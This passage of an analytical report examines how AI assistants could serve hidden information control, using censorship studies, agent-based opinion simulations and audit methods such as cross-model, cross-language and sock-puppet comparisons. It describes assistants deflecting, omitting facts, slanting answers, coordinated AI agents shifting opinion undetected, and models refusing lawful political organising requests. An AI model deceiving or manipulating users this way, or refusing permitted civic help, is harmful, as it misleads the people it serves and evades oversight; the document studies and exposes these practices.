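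S is the important quantity for a controller because it is an expectation about other people. An assistant could influence what the nurse thinks her neighbours believe without changing her own opinion of the factory. If she asks whether anyone else is worried and it replies that most residents have accepted the official explanation, she may keep her doubts to herself. If her neighbours get the same reply, they may stay quiet too, and then all of them will have detected the lie without it becoming public knowledge.

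### Where control can enter an AI system

Developers use methods called alignment to make AI systems follow human intentions. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that these methods would work equally well for a censor, since they work the same way regardless of whose intentions the system follows. They examine the training data, the later tuning, and the instructions and filters that operate while people use the system.

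Controlling the training data takes the most effort, because it requires access to the whole training process and a great deal of computing power. But it has the deepest effect, because a model can't supply a fact that was missing from its training data. It can also slant other developers' models without their intending it. Ball and Hackemann attribute some of the self-censorship of Western models in simplified Chinese to the state's existing controls on the Chinese text available for training.

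Tuning a model is cheaper, and a developer can do it by choosing raters who share its views or by writing principles for the model to follow. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The effects of tuning stay in the model, although skilled users can sometimes get round them.

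Hidden instructions and filters take little effort to add and work immediately, but they leave the model's knowledge unchanged. They can also fail publicly. After xAI instructed Grok in 2025 to be more "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Hitler.

The fastest and most personal kinds of control are the most likely to leave a prompt or a filtered answer for someone to find. No one could have trained a model in advance to leave out a gathering that families arranged after an explosion, so the controller would have to add an instruction that week or rely on a general aim already trained into the model. The system also has to tailor its answer to the nurse when she asks, because that is when it consults its notes on her. Control through training leaves less evidence but takes longer to change.

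Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that a government doesn't need any of this because it can simply ban the models it dislikes. China does keep Western models out. But a ban is visible, unlike a gap in a model's training data.

### What it would be like to use

If a controller followed the theory and the patterns found in Chinese censorship, its regime would seem fairly free to the people living under it. The nurse could call the mayor a crook, and her assistant would help her write to the council about him. The assistant would be accurate about bus times, medicines and most foreign news, which would give her good reason to trust it. It would seldom refuse a question. On a subject dangerous to the regime, it would give a brief, reassuring answer and then move on to something more cheerful, as the propaganda writers of Zhanggong did.

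The regime would mostly control what people could do together. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a social media platform decides which posts may circulate, whereas the developer of an AI model also decides which tasks the model will help with, including organising, drafting and translating. If the neighbour asked for help with an invitation to Thursday's gathering, the assistant might write a polite letter to the factory's owners instead. Researchers call this deflection, a reply that withholds the requested help without refusing the request.

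As Liu and colleagues note, only the user who receives a refusal sees it, and when the AI omits something instead, even that user sees no sign of it. There would be no cartoon policemen or deletion notices, and perhaps no list of banned subjects to leak.

A real regime might be clumsier, blocking harmless requests and so making its control easier to notice. A company that answers to a censor risks punishment for what it lets through but seldom for what it blocks unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues therefore expect companies to block too much, and they found in tests that current Chinese models refused some criticism that could not have helped anyone organise. A controller that ran the assistant itself would have less reason to be so cautious.

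### A simulation without people

Such a controller could also put artificial participants into public discussions. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 simulated users and 80 coordinated AI agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds. The simulated users were language models, each given the profile of a real Reddit user, including that person's initial opinion and how much it had varied in the past.

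The researchers compared the final opinions with those in a simulation without the 80 agents. The share of simulated users who held the view that the agents promoted rose by very different amounts:

| Subject | View promoted by the agents | Share without agents | Share with 80 agents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
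| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

He and colleagues suggest that opinion moves more easily where consensus is weak, and give capitalism as the example. Their figures make this doubtful. Without the agents, 89.4 percent of simulated users favoured capitalism and 79.5 percent favoured feminism, so the larger majority was the one that shifted.

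On abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. When the researchers removed the 80 agents at round 10, opposition to abortion ended only 1 point higher than it would have been without them. Removing them at round 30 left it 5.5 points higher, so an investigator who arrived at the end would have found changed opinions but no agents.

In another test, a single agent whose posts reached all 50 simulated users raised the opposing share from 10.4 to 42.9 percent. That is a much larger shift than 80 agents achieved on abortion among 200 users, and one persistent stranger probably could not do the same to 50 real people. Language models may be easier to sway. The simulation shows that one group of programs can push another in a chosen direction, but it doesn't show how far people would move, and it did not measure whether the simulated users noticed.

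It is still relevant to Kuran's theory, because people use online discussions to estimate what others think. Even if the eighty agents persuaded nobody, they could make the families near the factory believe that few others shared their anger. He and colleagues add that each message may look ordinary and that the influence appears only in the overall pattern, which individual users don't see.

### The same answer for everyone, or a different one for each

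A controller has to decide whether to tell everyone the same thing. Telling people different things lets it give each of them the version they are most likely to accept, but each choice is vulnerable to a different check:

| What the controller does | Check against an outside source | Comparison between users |
|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone the same falsehood | Exposes it for everyone at once | Finds nothing |
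| Tells people contradictory falsehoods | Exposes them one at a time | Finds the contradiction |
| Leaves the same fact out of every answer | Finds a gap if the source has the fact | Finds nothing |
| Stresses different true facts for different people | Finds nothing false | Finds differences that look like ordinary tailoring |

The two neighbours' original answers were careless by this standard. One blamed a storage tank and the other an electrical fault, so a short conversation would have revealed the contradiction. Among 100 neighbours there are 4,950 possible pairs. If one pair in a hundred discusses the fire in any detail, about 50 pairs will compare accounts, and a contradiction is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

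Now suppose the controller is more careful. The assistant tells the nurse that several workers are in hospital and that officials are testing the smoke. It tells her neighbour that there has been a fire, that workers needed treatment and that the owners have ordered an inspection. Every statement is true, and the two accounts agree. The nurse hears more about health and her neighbour, a campaigner, hears more about the factory's management, but a helpful assistant might tailor the news in the same way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that personalised assistants may cut people off from unfamiliar views without anyone intending it.

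Neither answer mentions Thursday's gathering, so comparing them can't reveal the omission. An outside source can reveal it only if that source mentions the gathering, and even then the omission may be innocent, because a short summary leaves most things out. If an honest summary picked five of twenty facts about the fire at random, it would omit the gathering three times in four, so two omissions prove nothing. Twenty honest summaries would all omit it only about 0.3 percent of the time, so twenty omissions would be good evidence of interference if the choices really were random. But honest assistants might all judge the gathering to be a minor detail. To rule that out, someone would have to show that the assistants regularly mention equally minor events that bring nobody onto the streets.

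*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) calculates how much a persuader loses when people compare private messages. In the paper's example, a seller knows whether a product is good or bad and privately advises three buyers, who know the rule the seller follows. If the product is good, the seller recommends it to all three. If it is bad, the seller still recommends it to the most trusting buyer every time, to a more cautious one half the time and to a sceptic one time in a thousand.

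This works well until the sceptic tells the others that she got no recommendation. They then know the product is bad, because the seller recommends good products to everybody. If each sale brings in 1 unit before costs, the seller's expected profit on a bad product falls from about 0.9 to about 0.002.

The seller can protect against this by sometimes withholding recommendations for good products too, so that a missing recommendation no longer proves the product is bad. The profit on a bad product is then about 0.22, a quarter of the original. Protecting against k leaks preserves 1/2^(k+1) of the profit, so protecting against two leaves an eighth. For some kinds of persuader, no method does much better, and a number of leaks that grows only logarithmically with the population can wipe out the whole advantage of private messages over a public announcement. If the persuader gains less from each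 additional person it wins over, the loss is smaller and grows roughly in proportion to k.

The neighbours are in a weaker position than these buyers because they don't know the controller's rule and because they expect an assistant's answers to vary, both by chance and according to the user. The seller has to sacrifice sales to create that kind of variation, but a controller would have it without giving anything up.

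### Would it stay hidden?

Some writers on the future of AI expect that most people would not notice such a regime. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) describes a future internet divided into a few territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions without feeling any pressure, because the limits of acceptable opinion are hard to notice if you never test them.

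In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said of this forecast that he had "basically missed". But he was unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda had been, and thought it might have been as large as he predicted without anyone realising. He said that a company that wanted to slant its assistant would do it in a way that outsiders could not see.

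That may be true, but it would let people keep believing in hidden control whatever the evidence. Kokotajlo also gave reasons to doubt that companies were doing it. No whistleblower had come forward, and a company would need a way to measure whether it was changing people's minds before it could train a model to do so. He suggested looking for effects on users, since each answer might look normal on its own.

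In *Persuasion Tools*, an earlier Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Kokotajlo expects persuasion technology to improve gradually, and defences to improve with it. He treats selective reporting as a much bigger problem than fake news. He argues that even a modest decline in the quality of public reasoning would make a society worse at noticing problems in general. Those problems would presumably include hidden control.

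*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) tells a story, labelled as speculative fiction, in which rival political camps each use their own AI. The AIs bet against each other, and the most accurate one wins at first. The others then learn to agree with it about precise, near-term facts while developing worldviews that are very hard to test. Evaluations still show which AI is the most accurate, but few people care. The story has several controllers, while an information control regime has one, but a single controller could also be reliable on everything people can check and use the resulting trust to mislead them about the rest.

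A regime like this may also be hard to sustain, because rulers need criticism to learn which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing. Guriev and Treisman cite earlier work showing that a ruler who censors to prevent protest loses useful information. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) adds that censorship always has an economic cost because it makes information more expensive, although targeted censorship lets a state keep using the internet to monitor people.

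Assistants could solve only part of the ruler's problem, because people tell them things they would never say in public but can report only what they understand. The Shah believed in June 1978 that the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe, and a controller that could read private conversations might have known better. But if the nurse believes that the smoke is harmless, she will blame her cough on a cold and tell her assistant so. The controller then reads a repetition of its own story. Officials who rely on the same assistants could be misled as well.

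People also talk to each other, and a controller can't be sure which conversations will happen, so telling different people contradictory lies is risky, as the seller's example shows. But talk is less effective at exposing omissions, and even a real discovery may not spread far. In Beijing, students who had read the foreign press passed on little of it to their roommates.

False beliefs about practical matters eventually cause trouble. If smoke is poisonous, people who breathe it will fall ill, whatever their AI assistants say. Guriev and Treisman similarly argue that a ruler can't hide a downturn from people who have lost their jobs. But people who know that something is wrong may still accept a false explanation of it. Kremlin spokesmen, for example, had some success blaming bad economic news on foreign enemies instead of censoring it.

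Leaving out the gathering causes no such trouble for the nurse. She is at home on Thursday when a few dozen people stand outside the town hall, and nothing that happens to her that day gives her reason to think the answer left anything out.

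## Comparing language models' answers across developers, languages and countries

The nurse can't tell that her assistant left something out, but a researcher could put her question to an assistant that the controller doesn't run and compare the answers. Researchers already compare models' answers in three ways. They ask models from different countries the same question, ask one model the same question in different languages, or send a model the same request several times and change only the country it concerns.

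### The same question to models from different countries

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four models from Chinese developers and five from American developers 145 questions about Chinese politics. To find subjects that censors cared about, they used the events in King and colleagues' deletion studies, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models all the questions 100 times, in a new random order each time.

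When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Chinese models might differ for reasons other than rules about what AI may say. Their developers may train them on more Chinese text, have less computing power or serve customers who want different things. If the Chinese text were the main reason, the language of the question should matter a lot. The models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American developers. Pan and Xu also found a much narrower gap between developers on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that Baidu's censored search engine still covers. Differences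 in computing power or customer demand would not explain why the gap narrowed on these questions.

ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models, and it was the only one in the test that predated China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. But its academic origins could also explain the difference, and one early model isn't enough to tell what the rules changed. Pan and Xu say they have not established a cause.

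Some answers were wrong. A Chinese model asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another answer challenged the question's premise, stating that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. An answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet according to law, but did not mention the Great Firewall.

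Wrong answers are weaker evidence of control than refusals, because a model trained on little text about someone may invent a biography. The error rates also overlap, with between 8 and 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu could assess. A confident wrong answer is also harder for a user to recognise as censorship than a refusal. Refusals can expose control to people who weren't looking for it. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

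Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Their paper, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, calls an open refusal to answer "hard censorship" and the omission or playing down of key facts "soft censorship". It uses both terms without assuming that anyone intended the refusals or omissions.

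The two Russian models refused most often when the question was in Russian and when it was about someone born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A model may therefore be especially likely to refuse questions about politicians in its home market even if no state has ordered this.

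Measuring omissions is harder because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues used the other models as the standard. If at least 80 percent of them mentioned that a general had committed war crimes, for example, the researchers counted a model's failure to mention it as an omission. With 14 usable answers, 12 mentions would be enough to count the other two as omissions.

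By this measure, Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out things that other models mentioned. Counting only refusals would have made it look open. But the evidence is thin. In the English answers, enough models agreed about a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so one omission changes its omission rate by 11 percentage points. Baidu's model also writes short answers, which leave out more even without censorship, and most of the models used as the standard were Western.

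The method would also fail if one controller ran all 14 models, because a fact that none of them mentioned would never become part of the standard.

### The same question in different languages

Comparing one model's answers in different languages removes differences between developers. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on how you define democracy.

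The example comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). For a more systematic test, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and showed nine research assistants each pair without labels. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

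An American company has no obvious reason to flatter the Chinese government in Chinese, so Waight and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' training text. China's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers across the country print as news. The researchers searched for passages from these scripts, and from a state-approved news app, in a large public collection of web pages that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese-language pages. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

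Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised phrases typical of state media. They gave the models the first ten words of each 20-word phrase. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

They also tested cause and effect with Llama 2, a model that Meta lets others download and modify. After further training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by date and topic, had a weaker effect. Training a finished model on extra text only roughly imitates how companies train theirs, but the experiment shows that the proposed mechanism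 can work.

Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it is the one we would expect from the Chinese evidence.

Waight and colleagues think states have so far influenced models' answers indirectly and unintentionally, as a by-product of filling the web with their own text. A difference between languages can therefore show that a state has shaped an answer without showing that it meant to. Matching answers don't rule out influence either. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the difference by translating questions behind the scenes, which would hide the influence but leave it in place. A controller could also write one approved account and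 have the assistant translate it for everyone.

Asking in two languages can also show that a model is withholding information. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, 32 English questions on subjects sensitive in China. The model answered all of them, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but then refused 3 of 16 questions in Chinese, some of them about Tiananmen. It had already given the facts in English, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the refusals. A bilingual person inside a regime could try this with a single assistant, if its developer had neglected to restrict one of the two languages.

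### The same request about a different country

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) held the language constant as well. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, tested ten models from six developers in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

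The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. The researchers sent all the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied to them.

Some models refused to criticise Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders. The same models then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. Someone who asked only about Xi could easily have believed the explanation, but asking about one other leader was enough to show that it was false.

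The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of countries differ in more than their laws. A flyer that is harmless in Chile could put a Thai protester in prison, so a model trained to protect users might refuse to help the protester. When the researchers asked whether they should join a protest, the models were more likely to advise against it in the restrictive places, and often mentioned safety and legal risk. But the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behavior, and the Board could not determine what caused the gap.

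### Organising and criticising

Liu and colleagues designed a tighter comparison of four Chinese models, four American ones and two small models that anyone can download. Their requests came from "an ordinary citizen" and covered 18 subjects, such as pensions, the minimum wage and voting rules. Some asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition drive or a one-day strike, while others asked for help with something a person could do alone, such as writing an opinion article. Half the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. All the proposed activities were lawful and peaceful.

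Each request had three versions, one set in Chinese cities, one in foreign cities and one in invented towns. Only the place names and the name of the government changed. This produced 18 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 requests, which the researchers first sent in English.

| Models | Refused, about China | Refused, about a foreign country | Refused, about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
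| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The invented towns show that naming a place was not enough to cause a refusal. The Chinese model Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a peaceful petition when the request concerned Canada, but when the same request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

All four Chinese models treated China differently from foreign countries. The smallest gap was 38 percentage points, for ByteDance's Doubao, and the largest was 79, for DeepSeek. Because two AI reviewers had classified the answers, people checked a sample of 480 without seeing the AI labels and found a similar gap.

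The design also separates organising from criticism. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused these shares of requests:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a solo task | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Help organising other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Averaged across each row, the refusal rate was 32.6 percent for solo tasks and 59.7 percent for organising, a difference of 27 points. Averaged down each column, the rates for supporting and opposing the government differed by 15 points. The models were more likely to refuse to help organise a pro-government rally than to refuse to help one person criticise the government. King and colleagues found a similar pattern in deleted posts, although the human censors were far more tolerant of criticism than the models were.

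To check whether the models refuse more requests about organising of any kind, Liu and colleagues included 12 requests about harmless community activities, such as a book drive for a library. Organising raised refusals by 8 points there, which leaves about 19 points that seem to depend on politics. This remainder is uncertain because the study had only four Chinese models, and it was not statistically significant in the test that allows for the small number of models (p = 0.26). Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Alibaba's Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but DeepSeek refused slightly fewer requests to organise than requests to act alone. The evidence that Chinese models single out China is therefore stronger than the evidence that they single out organising.

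The Chinese models also refused much solo criticism, but not because they mistook it for mobilising people. The researchers gave them the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify whether each one involved mobilising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified solo political requests as not mobilising anyone 95 percent of the time. Doubao's refusals to classify requests revealed the boundary quite precisely, because it declined in 61 of 72 attempts when the request involved political organising in China and only once for any other kind of request.

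### A weak result for developers and a smaller pattern in American models

Liu and colleagues also compared the two groups of developers directly, and this gave a much less certain result. They used 58 requests for help with political abuses, such as manipulating an election or staging a coup, and matched them with 58 equally serious harmful requests that were not political. American models refused 64.7 percent of the political requests and 94.3 percent of the others. Chinese models refused 88.8 and 100 percent. The question is whether the Chinese models were stricter about politics in particular or just stricter in general, so the researchers subtracted one gap from the other:

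(88.8 − 100.0) − (64.7 − 94.3) = 18.4 percentage points

This suggests particular strictness about politics, but with only eight models, the difference could be due to chance. Of the 70 ways to divide the models into two groups of four, about 24 percent gave a difference at least this large. The result also depended heavily on two lenient American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. Without them, the difference was −0.9 points.

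Pan and Xu found a much clearer divide between developers, but their questions were about subjects that Chinese censors had already suppressed. A tester who doesn't know which subjects the controller wants suppressed may choose questions that don't distinguish a controlled model from a merely cautious one.

The American models refused 23 percent of the citizens' requests about China and none about other real countries. Their refusals also rose from 0.5 to 15 percent when requests involved organising. An auditor who had tested only these models might have concluded that Beijing controlled them. State-influenced training text could explain the refusals, as could concern for people who might be arrested, but the experiment can't distinguish the two. The Chinese models differ in the size of the effect, with a gap of 62 points between China and a foreign country compared with 23 for the American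 models. Researchers needed the American models to learn that a 23-point gap can arise without Chinese control.

### Answers that a count of refusals misses

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organising was about the same, but the gap between China and a foreign country fell from 62 points to 18, partly because the models withheld help differently. Deflections, which sent the user to official channels or gave heavily hedged, partial help, made up 23 percent of their answers in Chinese, compared with only 2 percent in English.

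Such a deflection passes as an answer if only open refusals are counted. When the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rose from 18 to 32 points. Deflection therefore accounts for about a third of the apparent difference between the languages, and the rest is unexplained. The Oversight Board partly avoided this problem by counting evasive responses as refusals, including satirical limericks that contained no criticism.

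Frank found signs of a similar change over time. The version of Qwen that Alibaba released in April 2025 refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, while two versions from February 2026 refused none. An AI judge scored how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's account, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda), and the average rose from 4.83 to 5. On matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio, the models scored about 1. Someone who counted only refusals would have concluded that Alibaba had lifted its restrictions.

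The comparison used only sixteen questions, and two of the answers from one of the newer models were short scripted replies that could be counted as refusals. The slant was also already close to the maximum before the refusals stopped, so the main change was that fewer users would see a refusal, which is an open sign of the slant.

Researchers often measure refusals because people agree on what counts as one. Two people who independently reviewed 128 answers for Frank agreed perfectly on which were refusals, but their agreement score for evasion was 0.40, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate check, AI judges reported two to three times as much political evasion as human reviewers did. A controller that replaced refusals with evasive answers would therefore make its interference harder to measure and to notice.

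Omissions are even harder to detect than deflections. An auditor can spot a deflection by comparing the answer with the request, but needs outside information to know that a fact is missing.

Small tests can also mislead. Frank screened dozens of models with eight questions about China and eight matched Western ones, then repeated the screen with 32 of each. One version of Kimi censored the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than the Western ones in the small screen, but only 9 points more often in the larger one. Baidu's model censored the Chinese subjects 50 points less often in the small screen and 74 points more often in the larger one. With eight questions, one changed answer moves the rate by 12.5 points, so a user who tried only a handful could badly overestimate or underestimate a model's censorship.

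### If every assistant had the same controller

The studies by Pan and Xu and by Noels and colleagues both required rival models. Comparing answers across countries or languages requires only one model, so the nurse could try it herself. She could ask for help with a petition about a factory abroad, then with one about the factory down the road. If her assistant helped only with the foreign petition, she would have reason to be suspicious. But she would need uncontrolled models to learn how large a difference ordinary caution can produce.

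A controller could also defeat her test by making the assistant equally unhelpful with both petitions. It would lose little by doing so, since few residents need to organise anything abroad. Changing the country in her question also wouldn't reveal that the assistant had left out a particular local event, such as Thursday's gathering, because no foreign town has a matching event to compare it with.

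The auditors also worked outside the control of the governments whose influence they were studying. Someone in China could not easily repeat Pan and Xu's comparison, because the government has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. The auditors could also use independent models to process their results. Noels and colleagues used Gemini to search for omissions in their collection of more than 150,000 answers, and Liu and colleagues used AI reviewers. If the controller ran every available model, investigators would have to read the answers themselves, as Waight and colleagues' nine assistants did, or rely on the controller's models to check their own answers.

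Even working from outside, most of these researchers tested models through the interfaces that developers use to build products, which can behave differently from consumer apps. The Oversight Board switched off the optional safety filters. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw Baidu's chatbot tell the user to change the subject and then erase the conversation, a behavior their main experiment did not measure.

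None of the tests gave the assistant a record of the user's past. Liu and colleagues sent every request in a new conversation and said only that the sender was an ordinary citizen. The nurse's assistant has years of notes about her, so researchers would have to vary the user as well as the question to find out how it treats her. If the controller hid the gathering only from people who lived near the factory, a researcher in Melbourne could ask about the explosion and get a full account, including when and where the families planned to meet.

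## Comparing what a system shows to different people

To expose a local omission like this, someone has to compare the answers that people in different places receive. The nurse could ask a cousin in the capital to ask his assistant the same question. If his answer mentions Thursday's gathering and hers does not, the difference could be due to information control, chance, or an assistant having learned that she likes short answers and he likes detail.

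To account for chance, she can ask the same question 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and have her cousin do the same. If 11 of her answers and 13 of his mention the gathering, the first two answers probably differed by luck. If none of hers and 13 of his mention it, luck is a very poor explanation. Repeating the question measures noise, which is how much the answers vary when nothing about the user has changed.

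Repetition would not tell her which difference between her and her cousin mattered. She is older, lives somewhere else and has spent years asking her assistant about other things. Researchers can avoid this problem with sock puppets, accounts they run themselves to see what a system shows a given type of user. They can set up two accounts that match in everything except the home address and ask both the same question at the same moment, since news changes by the hour. With many accounts, they can randomly choose which ones get an address near the factory. The two groups will then be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought of. If the answers they receive differ by more than noise can explain, the address is the likely cause.

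### Borders that depend on who is looking

Online maps are easy to compare because a map of the same place on the same day has almost no random variation. *MapWatch* (Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that downloaded Google's and Microsoft's maps as people in 250 countries and territories would see them. Both companies' servers accept a two-letter country code, so the program could request the same map square as if from Russia, then Ukraine, then everywhere else. It reduced each image to a short digital fingerprint. If two countries' fingerprints for the same square differed, their users were seeing different maps.

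The first full download, in January 2015, showed different borders in six territorial disputes. On Google Maps, Russians saw a solid line between Crimea and Ukraine, Ukrainians saw no line, and everyone else saw a dashed one. China looked about 21 percent larger on the version for mainland Chinese users than on the others, mostly because that version marked much of the South China Sea as Chinese. Microsoft showed Argentina's claim to part of Antarctica only to Argentines. A seventh case appeared in May, when Google added a border around South Ossetia, inside Georgia, but did not show it to most of the world.

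Many other differences were harmless, such as city names in the local language. The maps also changed constantly as the companies redrew lakes and moved towns slightly. To find the few changes that involved borders, the team paid online workers about $298 a month to look at old and new images of the same square. The workers flagged 127 real border changes and 298 false ones, and the researchers checked them all themselves.

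The audit took little effort because the program had only 250 versions to request and could ask for any of them. Ordinary users saw no notice on Google's maps that other versions existed and had no setting for choosing one. Soeller and colleagues expected that if the major map companies all agreed on a version, their users would have no easy way to find out that people elsewhere saw a different one. The practice continued, and infoDOCKET's *Google Redraws the Borders on Maps Depending on Who's Looking* (2020) carries a press report that the line between Morocco and Western Sahara disappeared for people viewing the map from Morocco.

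The comparison showed what different people saw, but not who had decided what to show them. China and India both legally require maps to show their own territorial claims, which explains some of the differences. But Google still drew the map that the Chinese government wanted even after withdrawing its services from China in 2010. Soeller and colleagues could not tell whether Google was obeying the law, answering a request or trying to improve relations.

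### Chat accounts registered in China and abroad

WeChat, the most popular chat app in China, treats users differently according to the phone number they first signed up with. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, used four accounts: two opened with mainland Chinese numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number. The group used them to test 26,821 words and phrases it had found on the blocking lists of other Chinese apps.

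In group chats, WeChat often blocked combinations of words that it let through separately. One message from a Chinese account mentioned a birthday on 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, and said that the writer was a student reading about democracy movements. Nobody received it, although each of its three phrases arrived when sent alone. People who had signed up with a Chinese number were still filtered after they moved abroad or linked a foreign number.

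WeChat used to tell senders when it had blocked a message. By 2016 it told neither the sender nor the receiver, and Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) describes the same practice. Two users could discover a missing message only by comparing their chat logs. A difference between chat logs is easier to interpret than a difference between assistants' answers, because the sender and receiver should see the same message.

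The results also changed over time. In June 2016, WeChat blocked the name of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in private chats between two Chinese accounts. When the researchers tried again in August, with one Chinese and one American account, the name went through. Someone who tested only in August would have missed the earlier blocking.

Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) later used paired groups of accounts to test whether WeChat inspected files that users outside China sent to each other. WeChat delivered these files normally, so the users had nothing to notice. But it kept a list of fingerprints of forbidden files, which it used to block those files instantly on Chinese accounts. If WeChat added a new file's fingerprint to the list after only users outside China had exchanged the file, it must have inspected their messages.

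The researchers made 60 copies of a forbidden cartoon of Liu Xiaobo, each altered invisibly to give it a new fingerprint. They sent the copies between Canadian accounts and, a minute later, to a group that included a Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 60. This result alone was not conclusive, because WeChat could sometimes recognise a new image the first time it was sent. The researchers therefore sent 60 other copies straight to the group, and WeChat blocked 49 of them.

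So most of the first 60 images would have failed to arrive anyway. The evidence is that all 11 images that got through were in the second set. If sending images between Canadians first had made no difference, this would happen by chance about 3 times in 10,000. The result was even clearer for documents, because WeChat could not yet recognise new ones instantly. It blocked all three documents that had been sent between Canadians first, and none of the more than 100 that had not.

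### A random bug or something else

The researchers in these studies knew which characteristic to vary. Researchers who don't know can still check whether the people affected have something in common. In 2018, Twitter (now X) denied that it shadow banned users and attributed some of the reported cases to bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested whether a random bug could explain its observations.

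The researchers looked for three restrictions that an outsider can detect. Twitter might leave users out of its search suggestions, leave them out of search results even when someone typed their exact name, or replace their posts with a notice that the tweet was unavailable. In April 2020 the team checked more than 2.5 million profiles. They started with celebrities, members of the French parliament, known bots and randomly chosen accounts, then followed replies and retweets to find the accounts connected to each one.

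For the main test, the team used only the roughly 424,000 profiles around the randomly picked accounts. On average, Twitter had restricted 2.34 percent of them. If a bug had affected each user independently, every neighbourhood should have had about this share. One neighbourhood of 703 users should have contained about 16 restricted profiles, but it contained about 319, or 45 percent. If the bug explanation were right, the probability of this would have more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. Across the sample, people who interacted with a restricted user were almost four times as likely as others to be restricted themselves.

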